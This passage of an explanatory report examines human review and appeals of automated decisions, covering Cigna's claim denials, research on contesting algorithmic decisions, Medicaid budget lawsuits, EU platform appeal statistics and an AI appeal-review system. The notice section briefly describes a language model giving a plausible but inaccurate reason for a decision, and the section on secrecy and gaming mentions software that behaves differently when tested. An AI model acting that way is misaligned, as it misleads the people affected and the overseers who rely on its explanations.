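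At that average, 300,000 reviews took about 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, or roughly 75 doctors working full-time for the two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, told ProPublica that reviewing every denial by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. The claims were typically for a few hundred dollars each, about as much as an ordinary review could cost.

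Cigna called the story misleading. It says PxDx is simple code matching that involves no AI, applies to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and pays 94 percent of the claims automatically. Cigna also says the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it, and most patients don't have to pay if a claim is denied. A doctor's office can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, the company also says a physician individually reviews claims that don't match, in groups of no more than 50.

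A wrong code is easy to fix, and refusing to pay $350 for a blood test is less serious than ending someone's nursing care. But the quality of the human review depends little on whether the software counts as AI or on what share of claims never reach a doctor. Cigna has denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them, but it did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers. It is hard to see what a doctor could examine in 1.2 seconds beyond the software's result.

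Cigna's reviewers were qualified doctors, but the company sent them monthly scorecards showing how fast they cleared these cases. In that respect, their incentives were closer to those of the Amazon Mechanical Turk workers than to those of experts in a careful study.

A class action over PxDx is also continuing. The two sides were still taking testimony when they filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) in August.

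### Which arrangements help?

An agency or insurer could change the way people review decisions in several ways. The evidence for them is uneven.

The safeguard with the best experimental support is having reviewers decide a case before they see the AI's recommendation. According to *Trusting the Tool*, people rely less on bad advice if they have to make their own decision first. But if reviewers have to work through the whole case themselves, the software may save little time. An agency could limit the extra work by hiding the recommendation in a random share of cases and comparing the results.

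This method is harder to use on appeal because someone who reviews only denials already knows the earlier outcome. The agency can still hide the AI system's score and explanation from the reviewer.

A second reviewer has no earlier decision of her own to defend, but she may repeat the first reviewer's mistake if she sees the same file and the same AI output. Suppose each reviewer misses 30 percent of errors. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss 9 percent of errors. But if both trust the same misleading score, and the second reviewer therefore misses 80 percent of the errors the first one missed, both will miss 24 percent.

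Cigna's PxDx process refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland. On appeal, a different Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, although documenting one would normally have required a test. An outside doctor then read the medical record and found the test justified, seven months after it was done. This is one case, but it suggests that a reviewer's independence from the insurer can matter more than having a second reviewer at the same insurer.

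In *Challenges in Reviewing Automated Decision-Making in UK Administrative Justice*, Alshehri (2025) analysed documents from British courts, tribunals and ombudsmen and identified a lack of technical expertise as one of three main obstacles to reviewing automated decisions. A tribunal can often correct a single outcome without that expertise, but it would struggle to tell whether a statistical model is at fault.

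New evidence helps reviewers correct errors that they could not find in the original file, however closely they read it. The workers in Allegheny County and the more successful bail judges seem to have benefited from facts that the score did not include. However, neither case was an experiment in adding evidence, and the less successful judges used extra facts badly.

An interview can produce a new record and let the reviewer test it with questions. Disability claimants win far more often before a judge than at the paper review, but this doesn't show how much talking to them helps, because those who reach a judge have chosen to continue, often with new medical evidence, and the judge is a different kind of decision-maker. A fair test would randomly assign similar appeals to an interview or a paper review, then have experts check the results.

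Reviewers could be required to give their own reasons for each decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability, which gives some indirect support for this idea. A reviewer who must explain why a warehouse worker can sit for six hours, for example, has to look for evidence that she can. But the requirement does little good if software drafts the explanation and the reviewer only signs it. Reviewers should also have to give reasons whether they agree or disagree with the AI system, because requiring them only for disagreement could discourage useful overrides.

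None of these arrangements will help much if a reviewer has 1.2 seconds per case or fears for her job. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training reviewers on cases where the machine is known to be wrong, telling them clearly that they may override it, and making sure that doing so doesn't hurt their careers when managers measure speed. An agency could also mix such cases into the normal workload, along with cases where the machine is known to be right, to measure *h* and *f* directly.

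### Why an appeal is different

Most of these studies concern people who approve or reject an AI system's initial recommendation. In an appeal, the reviewer also hears from someone who disputes the system's answer, which people in these studies usually did not.

The appellant can tell the reviewer where to look. A reviewer who has to search a 600-page medical file for an unspecified mistake will probably miss it, but can quickly check a claim that the software matched the wrong person's wages. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations of AI output can increase over-reliance in general, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A good argument on appeal similarly makes checking easier. The appellant may also bring facts that the software never had, such as a new scan or an account of her day.

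Appeals may also contain a higher share of errors. The effect on the value of review can be large, even if the reviewer is no more skilled. In this invented comparison, she again overrides half of the wrong decisions and 5 percent of the right ones:

| | 1,000 first recommendations | 1,000 appealed decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 100 | 500 |
| Errors she corrects | 50 | 250 |
| Errors she introduces | 45 | 25 |
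| Wrong after review | 95 | 275 |

The same person removes 5 errors in the first job and 225 in the second. She may also pay closer attention in the second, because in the first she sees nine correct recommendations for every wrong one and has good reason to expect the next to be correct.

In an appeal, though, the original decision also anchors the reviewer. It is official, a colleague may have signed it, and reversing it may take more work than leaving it alone. At higher levels, the law may require the reviewer to defer to it. An appellant who knows only that her claim failed can't point to a specific error, such as incorrect wages or a missing scan, so the reviewer has to search the whole file.

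## What information does a person need to contest an AI decision?

An appellant usually needs more than her refusal letter to point to a specific error. The information she needs depends on whether she thinks the decision was right.

### Recourse and contestation

Suppose a bank's software refuses a woman a loan. If she accepts that she is a poor risk today, she wants to know what to change before she applies again. Researchers call this recourse. If she believes she would have repaid the loan, she wants evidence that the refusal was a mistake, so that she can contest it.

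Much of the technical work on explaining AI decisions is about recourse, meaning what a person can do to get a better result. The standard tool is the counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change that would have led to a different decision: "We would have approved the loan if your income were €4,000 higher." A bank can find one by feeding altered applications to the software until one is approved, without revealing how the software works. The applicant can understand the explanation and may be able to act on it. But it relies on the bank's record of her income and the weight the model gives to income, and either could be wrong.

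Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, give an example from a model they trained on German credit records. It refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 marks but would have approved the same person for 1,382. An applicant who only wanted a loan could use this information to ask for 38 marks more, but someone contesting the refusal would suspect a fault in the model. The model was in fact poor, because the researchers had deliberately let it fit its training data too closely. It classified 68 percent of new applicants correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct for about 70 percent.

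### Right about the person, or right on the evidence

A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, but it can't know in advance who they are. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore use two standards of correctness, and compare both with what the software does:

| | Approve the loan if |
|---|---|
| Normatively correct decision | *y* = 1 |
| Epistemically correct decision | *p*(*x*) > *τ* |
| Actual decision | *p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ* |

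Here *y* is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she wouldn't. The true facts about her, of the kinds the bank considers, are *x*, and *p*(*x*) is the real probability that someone with those facts repays. The bank's cut-off is *τ*. The software has only the facts in the bank's file, *x̃*, and the model's estimate of the probability, *p̂*.

A bank can wrongly refuse someone a loan because her file contains an error, because the model misestimates her chance of repaying, or because the bank considers too little information about her. The last problem can affect many people even if the software works perfectly. If the bank requires an 80 percent chance of repayment, for example, it refuses everyone in a group that repays 75 percent of the time. Each refusal is justified by the information the bank considered, but three in four of those people would have repaid.

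"Normatively correct" means only that the decision fits the bank's own aims. Freiesleben and colleagues leave aside whether those aims, or the cut-off, are fair.

### Why a strange explanation doesn't settle the case

If two nearly identical applicants should get the same answer and don't, the software has made a mistake about one of them, but the mistake may be the approval rather than the refusal. Suppose a loan requires a 50 percent chance of repaying, and the model doubles every low probability. An applicant whose true chance is 20 percent gets a score of 40 and a refusal. A very similar applicant, whose true chance is 26 percent, gets a score of 52 and a loan. A counterfactual explanation would expose this inconsistency, but the mistake was approving the second applicant, and the first applicant's refusal was correct.

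Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for two other common methods. LIME estimates which details push the score up or down for people like the applicant. If it shows that a higher income lowers her score, some score near hers is probably wrong, though perhaps not by enough to change any decision. Anchors finds a rule, such as "a long loan and a nearly empty account", under which the model almost always gives the same answer. If that rule conflicts with a sound reason for approval, the model has decided some similar case wrongly.

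All this assumes that the applicant is right about what is reasonable. A 17-year-old and an 18-year-old can submit nearly identical applications, and a bank can still have a good reason to lend only to the older one. Most models also make some mistakes, so proof of an error in a similar case is only a reason to examine her case more closely.

### One refused applicant and three better grounds

Freiesleben and colleagues think three other kinds of evidence can justify a reversal. In this invented example, the bank's cut-off is 80 percent and the model gives the applicant 74 percent.

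Her file might list two missed payments that belong to someone with the same name. If the model gives her 86 once the bank removes them, she has a very strong case, because the bank could resist only by doubting the model it relies on. If it gives her 77, the error didn't decide the outcome. So she needs to see her data and have the bank rerun the model with the correct facts.

The file might instead be accurate but omit something important, such as a permanent job contract she has just signed. The contract may make the refusal wrong even if it was right on the facts the bank considered. She needs a way to submit the contract and a person with the authority to weigh it, since the model has no input for it.

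Freiesleben and colleagues support this ground with a proof that using more evidence can't increase the average number of wrong decisions. The proof in effect assumes a cut-off of 50 percent, and the result can fail at other cut-offs. Take 100 applicants who each have an 85 percent chance of repaying. With a cut-off of 80 percent, the bank approves them all and makes 15 mistakes. Suppose extra evidence splits them into 50 people with a 96 percent chance and 50 with a 74 percent chance. The bank now approves the first group, two of whom default, and refuses the second, 37 of whom would have repaid. It makes 39 mistakes, though it may lose less money because fewer people default. This is a reason to let people choose what to add rather than demand more information from everyone, but it doesn't weaken the case for considering the applicant's contract.

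Finally, equally good models might disagree about her. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random number that starts the process, so the bank could have ended up with many models that are about equally accurate overall. Suppose it trains 100 of them, and 35 would approve her. Freiesleben and colleagues measure the disagreement by the smaller share:

*θ* = min(share that approve, share that refuse) = min(0.35, 0.65) = 0.35

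Whichever answer is right, at least 35 of the 100 models are wrong about her, so the bank's way of building models had at least a 35 percent chance of getting her case wrong. It doesn't follow that this refusal has a 35 percent chance of being wrong. If refusal is the right answer, the bank's model and 64 others got her case right. A split like this seems a good reason to have a person review the case but a weak reason to reverse the refusal.

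### How much should she have to prove?

Huang and Grote (2026) propose a less demanding standard in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. They hold that information makes a decision contestable if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review. A counterfactual can meet this standard. For example, a job applicant who learns that the software would have offered him an interview if he were white has grounds to demand a review, even if another year's experience would also have got him the interview.

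This disagreement is partly about definitions, because Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would justify a reversal and set discrimination aside. The substantive disagreement is about how the organisation will respond to a challenge. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the bank wants the right answer and will change its decision when it sees good evidence, while Huang and Grote expect an adversarial relationship in which the organisation may prefer that nobody finds the error.

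That makes them pessimistic about explanations that the organisation chooses, since it can disclose a harmless counterfactual and withhold a damaging one. Checking every possibility also takes a lot of work, because software may treat people differently only for a combination of traits, such as race and sex together. With ten suspect traits, there are 1,023 combinations to test. A counterfactual is also the wrong tool for some errors. If a bank has recorded a mortgage applicant's debts incorrectly, showing her the record would be much simpler.

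Huang and Grote would let people choose which changes to test, up to a limit, with help from a case worker. In their example of why help matters, a hospital's model rates Yaojun, a vegan, as likely to develop chronic fatigue. The prediction looks sensible because vegan diets can lead to iron deficiency, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood condition that leaves him with too much iron. To contest the prediction, he would have to know how diet, iron and his condition are connected.

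*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) goes further and proposes a right to test the software after any seriously harmful decision. In an invented case, hiring software gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. Under the proposal, she can appeal on the basis of that result, and the employer has to justify the difference.

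Freiesleben and colleagues could reply that the test proves only that there is an error somewhere, perhaps in the score of the imaginary younger Maria. Stewart would make the employer find the error. This seems right for starting a review, because the employer has the data and Maria doesn't. Her complaint of age discrimination also doesn't depend on which score was more accurate.

Stewart cites 168 legal disputes over algorithms in support of the proposal. Among the resolved cases, people who had obtained evidence about how the system behaved succeeded in 101 of 109, compared with 1 of 11 for people without it. The quality of the organisation's explanation made no visible difference, and all four people who received a detailed explanation but no evidence lost.

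The gap is probably much larger than the true effect of access. As Stewart acknowledges, lawyers avoid cases they can't prove, and strong cases may be more likely to win access. The coding adds to the problem because, in borderline cases, Stewart counted plaintiffs as having some access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system. The measure of access therefore partly reflects the strength of the case. One person did all the coding, and the totals differ slightly between tables.

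### Idaho: a budget nobody could explain

Idaho's Medicaid programme gives adults with developmental disabilities a yearly budget for care, so that they can live at home rather than in an institution. In 2011 many people's budgets fell sharply. Richard Eppink, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho, asked the state how it had calculated them. The state replied that the formula was a trade secret, according to *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case* (Stanley, 2017). The ACLU sued in 2012, and within weeks the judge ordered the state to disclose the formula.

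The software turned out to be a spreadsheet. An assessor interviewed each person and scored their needs, and the spreadsheet added or subtracted money for each answer. It started one plaintiff's budget at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, and added $8,881.87 because of her living situation.

The worst problems were in the data behind those amounts. As Judge Winmill explained in his 2016 decision in *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*, the state had started with 3,512 records but used only 733, because many of the others had errors or gaps. One record showed a budget of $24 million. Department staff estimated that the formula gave 10 to 15 percent of people too little, but the department had never checked. Eppink told Stanley that each official he questioned thought someone else understood the calculation.

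Until the state abolished the practice, department staff reviewed some budgets by hand and raised 62 percent of them. Winmill took this as a sign that the formula was unreliable. But the figure covers only the budgets that staff reviewed, so it is compatible with their much lower estimate for all budgets.

The Idaho case also fits Stewart's list of five ways in which contestation can fail:

| Failure | What happened in Idaho |
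|---|---|
| The person gets no reason | The state called the formula a trade secret |
| She gets a reason but can't check it | Notices reported changed scores without explaining what the assessor had relied on |
| She has evidence but nowhere to use it | People could look at their scoring booklet but couldn't use it at a hearing |
| The reviewer has no clear standard | A higher budget depended on "health and safety", which nobody had defined |
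| She wins but nothing changes | The hearing officer could send a case back but couldn't change the budget |

The booklet mattered because assessors copied scores from it by hand onto three worksheets, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Without the booklet, people couldn't prove that an assessor had added up their scores wrongly or misjudged what they could do.

Winmill ruled that the formula's unreliability violated due process. He ordered the state to plan how it would repair and regularly test the formula, define "health and safety", let people use the scoring material in appeals, and find each person a competent helper. That June, Winmill's separate *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016) required the state to let people inspect and copy its budget-setting information with almost no redactions.

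### Arkansas and Houston

In Arkansas, disabled people learned their new hours of home care but not how the state's algorithm had calculated them. Their lawyers' questions exposed coding mistakes, including one in how the algorithm handled cerebral palsy that produced wrong results for hundreds of people. In 2018 a state judge blocked the algorithm because the state hadn't properly notified the public before adopting it.

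The Houston school district rated teachers with software from the company SAS that estimated how much each teacher had raised pupils' test scores. Teachers with low ratings could lose their jobs. SAS kept its calculations secret even from the district, so teachers couldn't verify their scores. The district also said that correcting one teacher's data would require rerunning the whole analysis, which could change everyone else's score.

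In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge allowed a trial on the teachers' claim that the district violated due process by basing employment decisions on scores from a company's secret algorithm. He thought the proper remedy for such a policy was to end it and let the company keep its algorithm secret. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify, so the case never established how many scores were wrong.

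The Arkansas case shows a gap in the theory. A person with cerebral palsy could have received too few hours of care because of a coding mistake, even if her file was accurate and she had no new evidence to add. Rerunning the software with her correct details would have repeated the error. Someone had to inspect the code or compare many people's results to find it, and few claimants could afford to do that alone. Eppink estimated that testing the Idaho formula cost the plaintiffs' side about $50,000. So each person needs her own data and the reasons for the decision, and someone acting for the whole group needs the formula, the data behind it and any test results.

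### Secrecy, gaming and overload

Companies object that disclosure gives away their property. The publisher that owned Idaho's scoring booklet warned of substantial losses if people copied it. Winmill applied the *Mathews* test and found that the risk of wrongly cutting someone's care outweighed this harm. He added that a court could limit the harm by disclosing only the scoring pages and restricting their use. Stewart's tests would also protect secrets, because they show how the software responds without revealing how it works.

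Requiring disclosure can still delay a new system. Idaho chose a replacement assessment, but its publisher refused to let participants see the user's manual. The plaintiffs weren't asking for unrestricted release, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023). After the court ruled for them, the publisher stopped working with Idaho, and the state had to start again. In March 2025 the court held the department in contempt because it still had no new budget formula, though the court blamed a different delay, not the choice of assessment (*Memorandum Decision & Order*, 2025). The state was still choosing a replacement that September, according to ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). An agency can avoid much of this trouble by settling the terms of disclosure before it buys a system.

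Another worry is that people who know which answers the software rewards will give those answers even when they are false. Stewart would limit this by allowing tests only after an adverse decision and capping them at 50. Huang and Grote accept that limits are necessary, partly to protect other people's privacy, but point out that limits also make real errors harder to find. The danger probably depends most on whether the agency can verify the answers. Lying about a salary is hard if the bank checks payslips. A family could more easily exaggerate how much help someone needs with dressing, but that is a reason to check the answer rather than hide the question, which would also stop honest people from finding mistakes.

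Organisations can cheat too, by making their software behave well during tests and differently in real decisions, as some carmakers did with emissions. Stewart suggests auditing without notice and keeping records that show whether the software treats tests differently.

The objection that people will get more information than they can use is harder to answer. Penny Klossner, who coordinated services for people in the Idaho programme, told the court that most of her clients couldn't read the notice and that none could prepare an appeal without a lot of help. Nearly 39 percent of participants had no legal guardian or conservator. A longer letter would not help people who can't read it. Even a capable person may not know what to look for. Huang and Grote compare her to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows all her own habits but not which one matters. A short notice, the full file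 on request and someone to help read it would serve most people better than sending everything to everyone.

### What a usable notice contains

Winmill rejected three versions of Idaho's notice. The third let an assessor tick a box saying she had "observed or verified" a change in someone's abilities, with no explanation. He suggested separate boxes for "observed" and "verified", and a required explanation whenever the assessor relied on something other than her own observation. A person could then tell whether to challenge what the assessor saw or a document she had read.

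For the warehouse worker with the bad back, a usable notice might look like this:

| What the notice gives | Example |
|---|---|
| The decision and its effect | We refused your claim, so you will not receive monthly payments |
| The part software played | A program recommended refusal, and an examiner read your file and agreed |
| The reason that decided the case | We found that you can sit for six hours a day |
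| The evidence for that reason | Your doctor's report of 3 March; we had no later scan |
| Facts to check | The jobs, wages and medical conditions we have on record for you |
| Any score, with its cut-off | The program scored your claim 41; it recommends approval from 50 |
| What could change the result | A doctor's statement of how long you can sit, and why |
| How to see and correct the file | Call this number for a free copy; we will run the program again with any corrections |
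| How to appeal | The deadline, whether any current payments continue, and who can help you for free |

The law does not always entitle a person to all of this information, and none of it helps if the letter never arrives. The score is probably the least useful item in the letter, and a person could learn almost nothing from it without knowing the cut-off.

A language model could write such a notice in seconds, but the reasons might be wrong even if every fact in them is true. If a separate program made the recommendation, the language model may have only the result and the file, and will generate a plausible reason from the file. If the same model made the recommendation, it still generates the explanation separately, and that explanation may not describe what produced the recommendation. The warehouse worker could spend weeks getting a doctor's statement about sitting when the program had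 refused her because of someone else's wages.

An agency can guard against this by recording the grounds when it makes the decision and using the language model only to put them in plain words. It can also test the stated reason by changing that fact in a copy of the file and running the program again. If the copy says the worker can sit for only 20 minutes and the program still recommends refusal, either the letter gave the wrong reason or it should have mentioned a second one.

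## How can an appeal system handle very large numbers of cases?

A clear notice helps people appeal, which makes more work for whoever decides the appeals. Online platforms already face this problem. Software makes most of their decisions to remove posts or suspend accounts, and users dispute tens of millions of those decisions a year.

### Two tiers for platform users

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which took full effect in February 2024, gives users two ways to appeal. One, under Article 20, is to complain to the platform for free if it removed their post, suspended their account, or left up something they had reported. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and the platform can't rely on software alone, according to the text of the law published by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

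Under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act, a user can take a dispute with a platform to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The platform pays the body's fees even if the platform wins. Cullen International's *Digital Services Act certification process for out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024) explains that the body can charge the user only a nominal fee, which the platform refunds if the user wins. The body's decisions aren't binding, but platforms must engage with the body in good faith.

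Users appealed 165 million decisions internally in the law's first two years, and platforms reversed 30 percent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). A blog analysis of the largest platforms' own reports, *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, has figures for the second half of 2025:

| | Internal complaints | Independent bodies |
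|---|---|---|
| Cases decided | 45.3 million | 7,770 |
| Decided against the platform | 39.1% | 85.5% |

Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but didn't report the outcomes. Reversal rates ranged from 9.6 percent at YouTube to 93.5 percent at the online shop SHEIN, with TikTok at 46.2 percent. According to the analysis, the reversal rate is the closest thing to a self-graded error rate. However, it covers only the decisions that people disputed.

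The independent bodies can handle their caseload partly because few people use them. Users submitted about one dispute to these bodies for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. If users had taken 1 percent of the 27.6 million unsuccessful complaints to them, the bodies would have received 276,000 disputes in six months instead of 14,989.

### Winning by default

The 85.5 percent figure probably makes platforms' decisions look worse than they are. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, asks the platform for the disputed content. If nothing arrives within 30 days, it can rule for the user without seeing the content. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives the results for April 2025 to March 2026:

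| Result | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| For the user, after reviewing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| For the platform, after reviewing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| For the user, by default | 7,378 | 72% |

Users therefore won 88 percent of all decisions but only 59 percent of those in which a reviewer saw the content. Default rulings were especially common in disputes over suspended accounts. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes of this kind but could review the content in fewer than 150. It sided with the user in 35 percent of the cases it reviewed.

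Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) records 43,000 disputes from October 2025 to September 2026, up from about 24,000 in the earlier, partly overlapping year. The centre more than doubled its case review team and cut its average turnaround of 65 days by two weeks.

Users won 74 percent of the nearly 5,000 newer decisions in which reviewers saw the content. A new kind of case, disputes over suspected scams that platforms had left up, explains only a small part of the rise. EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) reports that the centre found violations in 86 percent of more than 1,000 such disputes. Without them, the rate would still have been about 71 percent.

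### Who uses the independent bodies, and do platforms comply?

In the year to March 2026, 44 percent of the centre's eligible disputes came from people who wanted an account back, and 16 percent from people who wanted their own content restored. A further 39 percent were requests for a platform to remove something, usually someone else's post. Campaign groups file many of these requests. Three groups that monitor hate speech won 68 percent of more than 1,000 reviewed disputes, but the centre knows of only a handful in which the platform acted on the decision.

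Compliance varies greatly between platforms. Eder, Russo and colleagues report figures from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. TikTok handled the content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90 percent of cases, while Meta did so in about 13 percent. These figures include cases where User Rights agreed with the platform. Complainants got what they wanted 69 percent of the time at TikTok and less than 7 percent of the time at Meta. Some of the writers work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the system's growth.

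Some platforms justify not cooperating by arguing that they suspended an account for the user's behaviour, not for anything the user posted, which would put the dispute outside Article 21. The ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), a position paper from the dispute bodies, accepts this argument for cases such as hacking. But it objects that platforms also use it when someone loses an account after several posts that broke the rules, and that they often send a standard letter with no details of the case.

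YouTube said in 2025 that Appeals Centre Europe lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data, according to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. YouTube and the centre later signed a data-sharing agreement, but the centre asked YouTube's owner, Google, for more than 850 pieces of content in the year to September 2026 and received two.

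In November 2026, an outside study commissioned by the European Commission, *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, concluded that the system works but needs clearer law and better cooperation. The study didn't assess whether platforms were obeying the law.

### When an appeal takes minutes to write

A complaint to a platform can take a few clicks, but an appeal against a health insurer has usually taken hours of reading and writing. Language models can now draft such an appeal from the denial letter, the insurance policy and the patient's records. Services such as Claimable and Counterforce Health do this for patients, and *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (Semuels, 2026) encourages patients to use AI for their appeals.

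A high success rate would not prove that such a tool works. Medicare Advantage patients already win about 80 percent of their appeals on average, so a company whose customers won 80 percent would only match that average. To measure the tool's effect, researchers would have to offer it to a random half of patients with denials and compare how many in each half get the treatment covered.

The best-measured effect so far comes from the Dallas County property tax trial, in which a chatbot led more households to file their own appeals. The main result doesn't show whether more of them won.

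It is hard to find good public estimates of how many extra appeals AI has caused at tribunals, ombudsmen and insurers. A rising caseload isn't enough to show that AI is the cause. Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, but it had started accepting disputes about Instagram and suspended accounts in between. The appeal rate in Medicare Advantage rose by half between 2019 and 2024, but chatbots weren't widely available for much of that period. If tribunal staff notice that many submissions now read like a chatbot's, they have reason to investigate, but some of the people who sent them would have appealed anyway.

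### What more appeals would do to waiting times

The number of appeals could grow a lot because so few people appeal now. Medicare Advantage insurers denied about 4.1 million requests in 2024, and patients appealed 11.5 percent, or about 470,000. If easier drafting raised the appeal rate to 40 percent, insurers would receive 1.64 million appeals, about three and a half times as many.

Suppose staff can decide *C* appeals a year, and the number of new appeals jumps to *A* a year. If staff take cases in order, someone who appeals *t* years after the jump faces an added wait of

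(*A*/*C* − 1) × *t*

With *C* fixed at 470,000, the added waits are:

| Appeal rate | Appeals a year | Added wait after one year | Added wait after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 615,000 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 25% | 1,025,000 | 14 months | 28 months |
| 40% | 1,640,000 | 30 months | 60 months |

In practice, Medicare sets deadlines for these appeals, so insurers couldn't let the queue grow like this. They would have to hire people, deny fewer requests or spend less time on each appeal. If a review now takes an hour, the same staff would have to finish each one in about 17 minutes to keep up with a 40 percent appeal rate.

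### Fees and limits

An appeal system can limit the number of cases by charging people who lose. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, argue that free disputes reward quantity over quality. They write from the perspective of an industry partnership that runs a working group of platforms.

In a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec, people played a game that imitated content moderation. Providers made more accurate decisions when users could take disputes to an outside body. But the body's rulings were binding, and users paid a significant fee that they got back only if they won.

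The DSA has neither feature in practice. Sullivan and colleagues point out that users can pick a free body over one that charges, so fees tend to disappear. Hungary's body charged about €10 until its regulator cut the fee to zero in March 2026, and all eleven certified bodies are now free to users.

A refundable fee does discourage weak cases more than strong ones. Without a fee, a person appeals if *pB*, her estimated chance of winning times the value of winning, is greater than the burden *c*. With a refundable fee *F*, she appeals if

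*pB* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*F*

A €10 fee that is refunded to people who win costs someone with a 90 percent chance of winning an average of €1, and someone with a 10 percent chance €9. But people decide whether to appeal based on what they believe their chances are, so the fee also deters those with strong cases who expect to lose. It also keeps out people who can't spare the money while they wait. The fee seems more suitable for companies and campaign groups that file hundreds of disputes than for someone who has just lost a disability benefit.

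Limits on repeated complaints can also go wrong. The DSA lets platforms suspend the complaints of people who often submit plainly unfounded ones. The largest platforms imposed 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, twice as many as they imposed for repeatedly posting clearly illegal content. YouTube imposed 1.52 million of them, and it also had the lowest reversal rate of the big social platforms. Because each platform decides which complaints are unfounded, one that wrongly rejects someone's complaints may then wrongly stop accepting that person's complaints.

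### Sorting, grouping and conceding

Triage, which means sorting cases to decide which to handle first, can cut waiting times without extra staff. In a hypothetical backlog of 1,000 appeals, 300 involve an obvious mistake that takes five minutes to fix, and the other 700 take an hour each, for a total of 725 hours of work. If staff take the cases in random order, the average appeal waits about 362 hours of staff time. If they do the simple cases first, those wait an average of about 12 hours, and the others wait an average of only about 12 hours longer than before.

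Software could sort appeals by urgency, but its mistakes would be hard to see. Someone whose urgent appeal goes to the back of the queue may never learn why it took so long. An agency could check for these mistakes by pulling a random sample of appeals from the back and reading them early.

Grouping appeals helps when many of them raise the same question. In March 2026 the non-profit Vigilia Tech sent Appeals Centre Europe hundreds of disputes about racist comments on Instagram after a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray. Many of the comments compared Black players to monkeys, which Meta's rules forbid. The centre decides each dispute separately, and it found against Meta in all 20 it had reviewed by the time of its report. It could save time by settling the common question once and then checking only whether the answer applies to each comment. Australian tribunal members could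 have done something similar when they ruled on income averaging in 431 separate decisions.

Cases in a group may differ in a way that matters. One of the comments might quote the abuse to condemn it, so people need a way to show that their case doesn't belong in the group.

Some dispute bodies first send the user's explanation to the platform and invite it to reverse its decision, which avoids a full review if the platform agrees. This settled 35.8 percent of completed cases at User Rights, but only 16 of 165 at the Central European Appeals Hub in Slovakia. At User Rights, one platform conceded more than half of its cases and another about 2 percent.

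Concession gives the user a remedy sooner, so it is probably the best of these measures for clear errors. But even if Medicare Advantage insurers immediately conceded 35.8 percent of 1.64 million appeals, reviewers would still have about 1.05 million to decide, more than twice the number they handle now. A concession also produces no ruling for others to rely on, so the organisation has to record what went wrong to find similar cases.

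### A system that reviews rejected sellers

AI could also decide appeals, or prepare them for a person to decide. Du, Li and Huang (2026), in *Reviewing the Reviewer*, tested a system for sellers whom an online marketplace had penalised. Two of the three researchers work at Amazon. In the existing process, one employee makes the first decision on a seller's appeal, and a more senior reviewer looks again at the rejected ones. The system tries to predict the senior reviewer's decision:

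1. It identifies the first reviewer's reasons for rejecting the appeal.
2. It finds similar past cases and the checks that senior reviewers used to resolve them, such as confirming that a supplier exists.
3. It looks in the seller's file for evidence that would support each check.
4. It approves or rejects the appeal, or asks for a particular document if the file has no evidence for an essential check.

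The full system's decisions matched the senior reviewer's in 95.8 percent of test cases. Without the extra steps, the same language model's decisions matched in 70.8 percent, or 87.5 percent when it could request more information.

The test set had only 27 cases, far too few to support precise figures. Those three percentages correspond to 23, 17 and 21 correct answers out of 24, while the scores of some other methods fit a total of 27, so the methods may not all have been tested on the same cases. With 24 cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for the best result runs from about 80 to 99 percent. Senior reviewers had overturned 19 of the 27 rejections, so a program that approved every appeal would have scored about 70 percent.

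A live trial in early 2026 is better evidence. The system agreed with the senior reviewer in 132 of 136 cases (97.1 percent). Du and colleagues emphasise that it never approved a seller whom the reviewer rejected, which protects the marketplace. A seller would care more about the opposite error, and the system rejected one of the 48 sellers whom the reviewer reinstated.

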